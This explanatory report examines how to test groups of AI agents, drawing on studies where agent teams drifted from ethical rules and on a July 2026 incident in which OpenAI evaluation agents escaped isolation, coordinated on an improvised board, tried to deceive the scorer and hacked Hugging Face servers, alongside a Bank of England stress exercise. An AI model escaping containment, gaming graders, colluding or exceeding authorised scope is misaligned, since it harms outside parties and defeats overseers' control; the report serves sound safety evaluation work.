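To check whether the language models had simply rewarded cautious wording, the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals by what would happen if a company carried them out, without telling them which system had written each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the lone agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38, a clear gap but somewhat smaller than the one in the language models' ratings (0.85 and 0.42). The raters were not ethicists, and only one person rated each proposal, so the researchers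 could not measure how far raters would agree.

Shen and colleagues report a similarly large gap for Claude Sonnet 4, but no consistent gap for OpenAI's models. With GPT-4.1, lone agents and teams both scored low on ethics. GPT-5-mini teams did worse at business than lone agents, partly because they often failed to format their emails correctly. Because the rubric came from Claude's principles, the researchers also graded the GPT models against OpenAI's Model Spec. They again found differences in only some scenarios.

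All these models date from 2025, and the tasks were designed to set profit against ethics. The experiment therefore measures what a team does when it faces such a conflict, not how often ordinary work produces one. The evidence supports the researchers' claim, which is only that in some realistic situations a model keeps to its specification when it works alone but departs from it in a team.

### Why safe parts need not make a safe whole

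As in the refund loop, agents that each behave acceptably can still do harm together. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) calls a system's behaviour emergent when nobody could deduce it by studying its parts separately. Several ordinary processes can make a group behave worse than its members would alone.

Agents pass on errors and trust what they receive. An agent that reads another agent's report usually sees the conclusion but not the work behind it. A reviewer should catch mistakes, but reviewers in the software teams tended to run existing tests and approve the code. In one run, an agent asked a reviewer to approve a strategy that would have maximised misinformation. The reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm, yet it approved the request without pointing out the conflict. Shen and colleagues suggest that having a reviewer may even make the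 other agents less careful, since each can leave the checking to someone else.

Feedback loops are a different problem, because they need no error at all. Take the shop's agent and the courier's agent from the earlier example. Suppose the courier's agent answers every message, and the shop's agent answers nine in ten. After each exchange there is a 0.9 chance of another, so a conversation lasts on average:

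1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 exchanges

If the shop's agent answers 99 messages in 100, the average conversation rises to 100 exchanges, and if it answers all of them, the conversation never ends. An evaluator testing only the shop's agent would see its reply rate rise from 90 to 99 per cent and might well count that as better service. The length of the loop depends on the product of the two agents' reply rates, which neither firm can measure by testing only its own agent.

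A team can also work around a refusal that would have stopped the work if the agent were alone. In the consultancy, agents who were willing to take part stopped emailing those who refused, and the communication director wrote the proposal from what was left. Suppose a lone agent refuses a dubious request, and so blocks it, 30 per cent of the time. A team of five such agents that carries on unless all five refuse would block the request only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵), if they decide independently. Copies of one model would tend to refuse together, so the true figure would be higher, but it could still be far below 30 per cent.

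Finally, dividing a task can leave no agent responsible for the whole task. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering those concerns. If a manager does not copy a constraint into each sub-task, the agents doing the work may never see it.

One run of the news task shows how this can happen. The instructions asked for more than 5 million views, with misinformation in fewer than 5 per cent of the 50 recommended articles. A lone agent designed a formula that lowered an article's score if it looked false:

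score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

In the team, one agent wrote documentation that promised to minimise misinformation, and another wrote the ranking code:

score = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

In a hypothetical example, two articles each have a confidence of 0.9. The true article has an engagement of 0.6 and a misinformation risk of 0.1, while the false one has 0.9 for both.

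| | True article | False article | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone agent's formula | 0.6 × 0.93 = 0.56 | 0.9 × 0.37 = 0.33 | True |
| Team's formula | 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34 | 0.63 + 0.27 = 0.90 | False |

When used to recommend articles to readers, the team's formula did the opposite of what the documentation promised, though it would be a sensible way to decide which articles a fact-checker should read first. Misinformation made up 88 per cent of the team's recommendations and 20 per cent of the lone agent's. The team's list drew 4.1 million views, and the lone agent's drew 2.7 million. Neither program met either target. A lone agent could also get a formula backwards, and the average gap between the team and the lone agent on this task was much smaller than in this run. But a lone agent can see both the documentation and the code, whereas nobody in the team compared them.

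These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the measured gap. Researchers could test them directly by copying the full instructions into every sub-task and checking whether the gap shrinks. Shen and colleagues suggest studying monitor agents and organisation-wide constraints as possible remedies.

### Classifying interaction risks

Testers can start with known interaction failures. Shapira and colleagues identify four ways a second agent can make matters worse: agents can spread unsafe practices along with useful knowledge, reinforce each other's mistakes, confuse identities in shared channels, and make it harder to trace who caused a harm.

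Darius and colleagues look at larger systems, using invented scenarios rather than experiments. In one, AI agents trade and manage electricity in a smart grid. The agents might all buy or sell at once, keep prices high without explicit agreement, or develop ways of communicating that nobody designed. Researchers have studied some of these patterns in simulated markets. In the other scenario, welfare agencies use interacting agents that gradually come to score citizens, although no one has built a scoring system.

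The Australian report *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* classifies systems by who governs the agents. One organisation may control all of them, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on the open internet with no common authority. This determines who can run a test. A firm can test its own agents together, but it needs a supplier's participation to test them with the supplier's agents. Nobody can assemble all the agents that might meet on the open internet.

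### What a group test has to specify

A test of a group of agents needs a description of the group, in addition to the tasks, grader and pass mark needed to test one model. Shen and colleagues describe an organisation formally by its models, the role given to each agent, and the links along which agents can send messages. They then score what the agents do at each step separately for usefulness and harm. The table compares their consultancy with a possible test of the refund agents.

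| What the tester decides | The consultancy | A test of the refund agents |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents | Managers, specialists and interns, each with a set role | The shop's and the courier's agents, with the instructions and tools they use in practice |
| What connections | Email, limited to each agent's contact list | Messages between the two, and a shared record of payments |
| How many rounds | Repeated rounds of email, leading to one proposal | Enough to reach a spending limit, or to show that offers have stopped rising |
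| What counts as harm | A proposal that departs from Claude's principles | Total compensation above a fixed amount for any one complaint |

The number of rounds can change a test's result. Shen and colleagues note that an organisation's work may get worse over time, so a test that stops at round five may pass a group that would have failed at round fifty. The definition of harm matters just as much, because a tester who checks only whether each payment is within the rules will pass the refund loop.

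To compare a team with a lone agent fairly, the tester should also give the lone agent the same information and tools, and enough time to do the whole job. Otherwise, the test will also measure the effects of those differences. In the software tasks, the researchers allowed the lone agent more iterations so that it had enough time. Each group also needs many runs, because agents vary from run to run even when nothing else changes.

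### Too many groups to test

In a group of five agents with different roles, each agent may or may not be able to message each of the other four. That makes 20 possible links and 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of connection. If each agent could run on any of three models, there would be 3⁵, or 243, ways to assign the models, and about 255 million possible groups in all. With ten agents, there are more than 10²⁷ patterns of connection. Varying the instructions, the tools or the number of rounds adds further combinations.

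Testers therefore have to sample. Shen and colleagues drew 90 consultancies at random, each with 3 to 16 agents and varying roles and connections. The structure made little difference to the scores. Instructions mattered more, and adding even a few agents told to ignore ethics lowered a group's ethics score without a matching gain for the business. If that holds elsewhere, testers could put less effort into patterns of connection and more into which other agents are in the group, though a firm whose agents deal with strangers cannot control that.

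Sampling is better for estimating typical behaviour than for finding rare failures. Even if none of 90 randomly chosen groups fails, up to about 3 per cent of such groups could still be dangerous (at 95 per cent confidence). Testing agents in pairs also reduces the number of tests. Five agents make only ten pairs, and testing those might be enough to find a loop like the one between the shop and the courier. Pairwise tests would miss failures that need more agents. For example, one agent might pass a false claim to two others, which both repeat it to a fourth. The fourth might then mistake the two reports for independent confirmation.

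### Small simulated groups and real deployments

Test groups may differ from deployed ones in important ways, including their size and the complexity of their work. The teams in these experiments had at most 16 agents. Shapira and colleagues report that Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, registered 2.6 million agents in its first weeks. The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 also involved far more agents than either study. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that real consulting and software work is likely to be much more complicated than their tasks and to involve many more documents.

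Differences between a test group and a deployed system could bias a result in either direction. A small test cannot show a failure that appears only when thousands of agents act together. But a deployed system may have spending limits, human approval and other controls that the test group lacked, and these might stop a failure that looked serious in the laboratory. Live experiments are more realistic but have their own problems. In *Agents of Chaos*, scheduled tasks often failed to run, and the agents rarely acted on their own initiative even after the researchers had fixed the software.

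The objection is strongest when someone applies a passing result or a measured rate from a small group to a large one. It is weaker when the test found a failure. If a team of agents reverses its own misinformation rule in a simple setting, the developer has reason to look for the same fault in a complicated one.

Researchers have responded with more realistic tests. Shapira and colleagues review methods that range from asking a model to spot hazards in a recorded conversation to running agents with real tools. One system between these two has agents interact with simulated users and tools over many turns. Researchers using this kind of test have found that single-turn tests can substantially underestimate risk. OpenAgentSafety runs agents on more than 350 tasks in sealed environments with a real browser, files and messaging.

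A developer could use these methods in stages, starting with simulated tools, which make thousands of runs practical. Groups that pass would move to real tools in a sealed environment, and then to a small live trial with spending limits and a person who can stop it. The developer would decide in advance which results at each stage would prevent it from going further. Staging would limit the damage from a failure that earlier tests had missed, but it works best when one organisation controls all the agents. If the agents will interact with unknown parties on the open internet, even the live trial would cover only the parties they happened to encounter.

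## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and isolated environment, and scored each one separately.

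Many of the agents got past the controls that isolated them from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

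### What separate scores leave out

A pass in ExploitGym should mean that one agent, working alone, exploited one flaw. It no longer means that once agents share their results. Suppose each agent has a 1 per cent chance of solving a task, and 500 agents attempt it. If they work separately, about five succeed and the evaluator reports a score of 1 per cent. If they share answers, the chance that at least one of them finds the flag is:

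1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

All 500 can then submit it. The score rises to nearly 100 per cent, although no agent has become more capable. The original 1 per cent would badly underestimate what the 500 could do together.

In July, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task within hours of finding one another. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent most of their later effort trying to find out how this check worked and how to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of this, including the sharing, raised the agents' evaluation scores. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

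A failed task could also conceal cooperation, because in a table of results, an agent that wrecked its own run while helping others looks the same as one that could not solve the task. Some agents risked their own tasks to run experiments for the others, and several crashed as a result. One agent, which coordinated much of the work, assigned others to recruit volunteers that had little of their computing budget left.

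Even a complete transcript from one agent shows only part of what happened. One agent suggested looking for Hugging Face credentials, a second found some, and a third later gained control of a server. Wijk and colleagues had to trace messages from one transcript to another to reconstruct this sequence. Of 30 agents they sampled at random, 9 had received work that originated with the same coordinator.

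Transcripts would still have revealed far more than scores, because the agents wrote openly about the board in their reasoning. If 20,000 agents were running, the 1,200 on the board made up 6 per cent, and a random sample of 50 transcripts would have included at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. But three hours after the first message, only 53 agents had posted, and a sample of that size would have missed them all about 88 per cent of the time. To catch the behaviour early, OpenAI would have had to monitor nearly every run.

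### Four patterns of misbehaviour

OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed to the incident:

- reward hacking, in which an agent earns credit in a way the designers did not intend
- persistence on tasks that seem impossible
- unauthorised communication
- agents adopting goals from one another.

An agent can show the first two on its own. In May, an agent in training was given a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and it tried to break through the restriction without help. The last two occur only between agents, so a test with one live agent, such as OpenAI's later message-board test, can capture only part of them.

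The patterns reinforced one another. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, which led them to the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join it. Agents on the board shared an aim, because a method of deceiving the scorer would help every agent that was stuck.

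In one exchange, an agent took on a goal from another. It was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems when it noted in its reasoning that the user had asked it to attack the test target, not an outside company, and it paused. The other agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in.

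Agents occasionally restrained one another, as they did in *Agents of Chaos*. One agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

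It is less certain how much the group added to the agents' abilities. Wijk and colleagues conclude that it reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This conclusion is most convincing for experiments that ended the run of the agent performing them, because a lone agent could not have used the results. For the other milestones, there is no comparison of teams with single agents like the one Shen and colleagues made. The reviewers also say that coordination may have distracted some agents from their goals, and they saw no agent find a general way past the scorer before 13 July.

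The two accounts differ somewhat on motive. OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary motive, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scorer. They had a language model classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled about 60 per cent as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent as mainly seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. The reviewers did not check these labels closely, and many agents had both motives.

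### Warning signs before the attack

OpenAI wrote its tests of contact between agents after the incident, so its earlier battery appears not to have tested for this failure. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, but parts of the incident had precedents. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, published a report on 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*).

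OpenAI's own staff had also seen the message board. The company's technical report describes several occasions on which someone noticed part of the problem:

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
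| 27 June | Suspicious network activity, which responders traced to agents using a message board during an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs of a break-in, after heavy activity by agents had brought down an internal service | OpenAI repaired and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity involving credentials on OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

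The May and June observations contained much of what a test for unauthorised communication would have revealed. The missing steps were to recognise that agents working together were a danger in themselves, and to tell the people who could stop the evaluation. In early July, OpenAI treated the problem as a security fault and closed the flaws it had found. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the board, which briefly came close to the thought experiment of cutting the connection between agents. But the agents still had impossible tasks and still tended to look for other agents, a tendency OpenAI thinks they acquired in training, and they had a new board by 8 July.

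A larger battery would therefore not have been enough. In April 2025, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts. In June 2026, it let the evaluation continue even though it had an alert and an accurate explanation of the alert. OpenAI now says that some of the early signals should have prompted a faster response. Both decisions are hard to judge without knowing how often similar doubts and alerts had turned out to be harmless.

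OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is encouraging but not a true back-test, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve how well its monitors recognise this kind of behaviour. Before the incident, OpenAI monitored chains of thought in much of its other work, but not in these evaluations. An alert also does not help if the person who receives it decides that the run can continue, as happened on 27 June.

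### A research model without its usual safeguards

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but without the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. The incident is therefore not a case in which a pre-deployment evaluation battery approved a model that later caused harm when customers used it.

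In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that two of the missing safeguards, its production harness and system prompt, could reduce a model's tendency to attack outside infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Another missing safeguard was OpenAI's auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen. OpenAI ran it on some of the transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

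However, a hundredfold reduction protects a large group less than it protects a single user. If one agent in 100 would start a message board when stuck, 200 out of 20,000 stuck agents would do so. After a hundredfold reduction, about two still would, and in July 1,200 agents met on a board that a single agent had started. The safeguards would probably also make other agents less willing to join, which might stop the board from growing. OpenAI would have to test the safeguards on a group of agents to find out.

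### When a test causes the harm

To measure the most a model can do, evaluators have to make an accident more likely. They turn off safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They also choose very hard tasks and allow the model far more reasoning than a customer could buy. OpenAI did all this with thousands of agents at once. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

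Bank stress tests carry much less of this risk. The Federal Reserve can assume a 58 per cent fall in share prices without causing any share to fall, although publishing bad news about a bank can hurt it. An AI agent under evaluation takes real actions on real computers, and these can affect systems outside the test if the isolation fails.

Evaluators could leave the safeguards on, but they might then underestimate what a model can do for someone who bypasses them. They could also strengthen the isolation. OpenAI had tested its isolated environments before July, yet the agents found unknown flaws and passed them on to other agents. Isolation strong enough for one agent may be too weak for a thousand that share every weakness they find. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents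 as agents become more capable.

Removing impossible tasks would barely affect comparisons between models, since no model can solve them. They are hard to identify, though, and ExploitGym included some by accident because it is often unclear whether a flaw can lead to a working attack. It would also help to let an agent report that a task seems impossible and stop without losing credit.

### The outside review

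At OpenAI's request, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their findings on the message board rest on strong evidence, including the messages themselves and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 random messages and looked for the agents that wrote them. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

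Repeat visits improved the review considerably. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They did not receive a set that included nearly every agent on the board until the third visit.

The review has important limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues state. OpenAI restricted it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. Almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreed questions also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's response was adequate. The reviewers could not run the internal model. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the reviewers say that, except where noted, it removed nothing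 important to their conclusions.

The three reviewers also had far more material than they could read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. These agents made mistakes that the reviewers did not notice for some time, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The reviewers found no case in which GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have detected a lie.

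According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that outside researchers should be able to run the models involved and search the training data. The July review met little of this more demanding standard, though it did provide transcripts and interviews with staff. METR had also said that a narrower first investigation could establish the basic facts sooner.

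Critics argue that a review on these terms was not truly independent, because METR and Redwood need OpenAI's goodwill to investigate future incidents. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. The reviewers acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Their account of what happened on the board is detailed enough to be credible despite these pressures. However, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of how training produced the behaviour and what staff knew beforehand.

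Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's account omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the intended flaw, which makes a simple misunderstanding unlikely. Without the prompt, other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly or see whether different wording would have changed the outcome.

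### What OpenAI changed in its evaluations

OpenAI disabled ExploitGym on 20 July and later shut down the research model. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for every evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule addresses the failure of 27 June by making a pause the default when staff are uncertain.

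OpenAI also says it will test alignment throughout a model's development, including in models it does not plan to release. Those tests would cover models like the one behind the attack. It is expanding its tests of interaction between agents and using audits to look for kinds of misbehaviour that its existing tests might miss. In training, it is adding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

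Most of these measures still examine agents one at a time. One exception is a planned set of rules for when staff must escalate a problem, which covers unauthorised coordination between separate runs. Detecting such coordination may require OpenAI to compare transcripts or watch the services that agents share, because a single message can look harmless. For example, the first post on the original board, on 12 May, requested a missing file.

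## The Bank of England's system-wide exercise, 2023–2024

Comparing separate records can reveal hidden problems in finance too. The Bank of England gave about 50 firms the same hypothetical crisis, asked each how it would respond, and checked whether their responses were compatible. The Bank of England (2024) describes the exercise as the first of its kind in the world.

The exercise assessed a set of connected markets. Unlike the tests of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, it did not test whether any one participant would survive.

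Two crises prompted the exercise. In March 2020, at the start of the Covid pandemic, investors around the world rushed to turn assets into cash. The September 2022 crisis was in the market for UK government bonds, known as gilts. Many UK pension schemes invest through liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which buy gilts partly with borrowed money. When gilt prices fell sharply, these funds needed cash, so they sold gilts, which pushed prices down further. LDI and pension funds sold about £38 billion of gilts in three weeks.

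### One shock, about 50 firms

The participants included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and guarantee it. They accounted for more than 60 per cent of gilt market turnover in 2023 and managed over 90 per cent of the LDI funds that use borrowing. The participating banks handled about 74 per cent of banks' gilt repo. A repo is a secured loan in which the borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back later, often within days.

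In the scenario, which lasted ten business days, geopolitical tensions erupted, gilt yields rose by 1.15 percentage points, the extra interest that investors demand on corporate bonds rose by 1.3 points, and a mid-sized hedge fund defaulted. The designers wanted a shock that was faster, wider and more persistent than recent ones. But no single price moved further than it had in some earlier ten-day period, according to *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 by the Banque de France and the Bank of England. The combination of moves was new, so the scenario was partly historical and partly hypothetical.

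The exercise went through these steps:

1. Firms supplied data on their holdings and on how they would respond to a shortage of cash. The Bank of England used the data to choose a shock that would force most of them to act.
2. In round 1, which began in November 2023, each firm received a day-by-day story and the paths of about 40 market prices and indicators. Funds, insurers and pension schemes reported what they would buy, sell or borrow, and why. Banks reported which clients they would lend to and how many bonds they would buy.
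3. The Bank of England added up the answers, scaled them to allow for firms outside the sample, and compared what the two sides of each relationship expected of each other.
4. In round 2, in 2024, it told participants what it had found. It also made the scenario worse to reflect their combined actions, with lower corporate bond prices and tighter lending, and asked whether they would change their plans.

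The exercise captured amplification in its fourth step, by using the firms' responses from round 1 to help determine the scenario for round 2. In an ordinary stress test, the designer fixes the scenario in advance and the firms' responses do not alter it.

### Loans that funds expected and banks refused

The shock caused about £94 billion of margin calls, which are demands for cash or securities to cover losses on borrowed or derivative positions. Pension schemes, liability-driven investment (LDI) funds and insurers faced most of them. They met the calls mainly with bonds they already held, then hurried to rebuild their reserves.

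More than half of the participating fund managers saw extra repo borrowing as a way to meet at least some urgent needs. The banks' answers implied that over a third of those managers had at least one fund that no participating bank would have lent more to. Banks were willing to renew nearly all existing loans but would have increased lending to fewer than one in five of the participating clients. They had enough money to lend, but most held back because a hedge fund had just defaulted and they were worried about which clients could repay.

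This mismatch did little direct harm in the scenario, because the funds wanted fairly small loans and could use their cash reserves instead. The Bank of England warns that funds with smaller reserves could have faced unexpected shortages. A fund surprised by a refusal might also sell assets as a precaution, and an investor might be unable to borrow money to buy cheap gilts.

Firms also disagreed about initial margin, the deposit that a clearing house requires against possible future losses. The median estimate from the clearing houses' members was nine times the clearing houses' own. Members assumed that deposits would rise about as much as they had in recent crises. But the clearing houses' models already included data from 2020 and 2022, so a similar shock barely raised their requirements. The members therefore overestimated the deposits they would need. After a long calm period, when those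 crises have dropped out of the models' data, the same method could lead members to underestimate them.

### How two firms can both pass

Two competent tests can both miss a mismatch like the one over repo. In an invented example, a fund has £40 million in cash, and its stress test includes a £60 million margin call that it must pay in cash. The fund plans to borrow £30 million from its bank against its gilts, which would leave it with £10 million, so it passes the test.

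The bank tests itself against the same shock. Its policy is to make no new loans to hedge funds after one defaults, and it assumes that its clients can meet their margin calls without selling bonds. On that basis it stays within its limits, so it passes too.

| | Fund's own test | Bank's own test | The two plans combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| New loan from the bank | £30 million | None | None |
| Fund's cash after the margin call | £10 million | Assumed to be enough | £20 million short |
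| Bonds the fund has to sell | None | None | £20 million |

Both firms used the same scenario and calculated correctly. If 100 funds had the same plan, they would have to sell £2 billion of bonds. If dealers would take only £1.5 billion at the current price, the price would have to fall. The bank's test left out the resulting fall in the value of the bonds it owns and of those it holds as security for existing loans.

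A supervisor could find part of the problem with less work by asking the fund to repeat its test without the loan. But the supervisor would first have to suspect that the loan might be unavailable, and one fund's result would not show how much all the funds would sell. Banque de France and the Bank of England report that participants used what they learned to reconsider their assumptions about how other firms would behave under stress.

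The shop and the courier could make the same mistake with their agents. The shop's evaluators might assume that the courier's agent rejects duplicate claims, while the courier's evaluators assume that the shop's agent has already checked for them. Both agents could then pass their evaluations even though neither checks for duplicates.

### How the corporate bond market seized up

The most serious result concerned sterling corporate bonds, which companies issue to borrow in pounds. LDI funds met their margin calls from reserves, then asked pension schemes for an estimated £16.5 billion to refill those reserves. Many schemes had agreed in advance which assets they would sell to raise the money, often including corporate bonds. Meanwhile, insurers sold bonds they expected rating agencies to downgrade, banks sold to reduce their own risk, and investment funds sold to meet investors' withdrawals.

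Pension schemes and LDI funds accounted for about £4 billion of the planned sales, insurers for £1.5 billion, and banks and other investment funds for about £1 billion each. Banks acting as dealers were willing to hold around £4 billion of these bonds, and five banks provided 85 per cent of that capacity. About £3 billion of sell orders found no buyer. When the Bank of England lowered prices further in round 2, a few insurers and pension schemes started buying, but about £2 billion of sell orders still had no buyer.

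The Bank of England calls this a "jump to illiquidity", meaning that sellers could find buyers quickly only by accepting much lower prices. Most sellers would have kept selling anyway, because they needed cash or were following a fixed plan. Potential buyers needed weeks or months to study the companies, get approval or raise money, and some would have needed loans from the same banks that were reluctant to lend.

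The exercise did not find a spiral like the one in 2022. Lower corporate bond prices did not cause large new demands for cash, so they forced few further sales. The market would probably have recovered as buyers arrived, though repeated episodes could make borrowing more expensive for companies.

The gilt market coped much better. After 2022, regulators had LDI funds hold larger reserves, and these worked in the exercise. Funds and pension schemes sold only about £4.7 billion of gilts, which banks and hedge funds bought. But the rush to refill those reserves caused many of the corporate bond sales. A replay of the 2022 crisis that covered only gilts would have shown that the larger reserves worked, but not that some of the selling pressure had moved to corporate bonds.

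The method also revealed a risk the Bank of England had not set out to study. Pension schemes planned to raise about £5 billion from funds that hold asset-backed securities (bundles of loans such as mortgages and car loans). That market could face problems similar to those in corporate bonds. It coped reasonably well with similar selling in September 2022, so the finding is only a warning. But it shows that asking firms for their own plans can uncover reactions the designers did not expect.

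In *The SWES*, a speech about the exercise, Foulger (2024) concludes that decisions that are rational for each firm can together create a risk for the system. The corporate bond result supports this, because pension schemes, insurers and banks each had a sensible reason to sell, and the problem was visible only in their combined sales.

### How far to trust the answers

Some of the results depended heavily on the firms' positions on 31 October 2023, and the reassuring result for gilts was already out of date when the Bank of England published the final report in November 2024. Gilt sales in the exercise used up 70 per cent of what dealers were willing to buy without charging more, and another £0.5 billion of long-dated gilt sales would have used up the rest. Hedge funds were net lenders in the gilt repo market in October 2023, but by the time the report came out they were net borrowers of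 around £50 billion. The Bank of England estimated that a similar shock in October 2024, combined with a 10 per cent cut in banks' repo lending to hedge funds, could cause up to £5 billion of additional gilt sales, more than doubling the total.

The scenario also limited what the exercise could find. Two weeks is too short for a recession to cause heavy losses on banks' loans, so the exercise did little to test whether banks would remain solvent. And banks cited the hedge fund's default as one of their main reasons for lending less. French authorities launched their own exercise in October 2025, but gave participants a severe ten-day movement in prices without explaining its cause. If French banks are just as reluctant to lend under those conditions, the British finding will seem less dependent on the details of its scenario.

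Participants reported what they thought they would do, but they might act differently in a real crisis. Banque de France and the Bank of England note that firms may check their answers less carefully when nothing binding depends on them. The errors could well make the results too mild. For example, senior bankers might be more cautious about buying bonds in a real crisis than their staff predicted. The sample also consisted mainly of large firms, and banks said they would prioritise larger clients if they had to cut lending, so smaller funds could face more refusals than the exercise suggests.

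Two rounds may also be too few to rule out a spiral, since a loop that builds slowly might appear only in a fifth or tenth round. But the Bank of England also asked participants about further price falls and tested some of its assumptions, so its finding does not rest only on the second-round answers.

Computer models avoid some of these problems. A central bank can run a model often, at short notice and for many rounds, without asking firms for anything. But a model needs rules for how firms behave, and rules based on average behaviour can miss the extreme reactions that cause trouble. Many models also assume that someone outside the system has enough money to buy whatever the firms sell, an assumption that failed in the corporate bond market. The Bank of England has since built models based on the behaviour that firms reported, which may combine the advantages of both methods if the Bank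 keeps updating them.

The exercise cannot be back-tested because there has been no real shock of the same kind, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) contains a little relevant evidence. Hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing appear to have contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. This fits the exercise's account of how firms amplify a shock, but it happened in another country's market and spread little to gilts.

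### When connections absorb a loss and when they spread it

Connections between firms can also make a system safer by dividing a loss among many firms. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi modelled banks that owe one another money, where a bank that suffers a large enough loss cannot repay its creditors in full. They proved that a densely connected network is the most stable kind when shocks are small and among the least stable when shocks are large.

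For example, suppose each of ten banks can absorb a loss of £10 million, and one of them loses £45 million. It fails, and its creditors bear the remaining £35 million. In a dense network, where it owes money equally to all nine other banks, each loses about £3.9 million and survives, so only the first bank fails. In a chain, where each bank has only one creditor, the second bank bears the whole £35 million, fails and passes on £25 million. The third then fails and passes on £15 million, and the fourth fails and passes on £5 million. The fifth can absorb that loss, so four banks fail in total.

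If the first bank instead loses £145 million, each of the other nine banks in the dense network loses £15 million, and all ten fail. If the banks had been in two separate groups of five, the first group would fail and the second would be unharmed. In the dense network, all ten banks fail once the initial loss exceeds £100 million, the most they can absorb between them.

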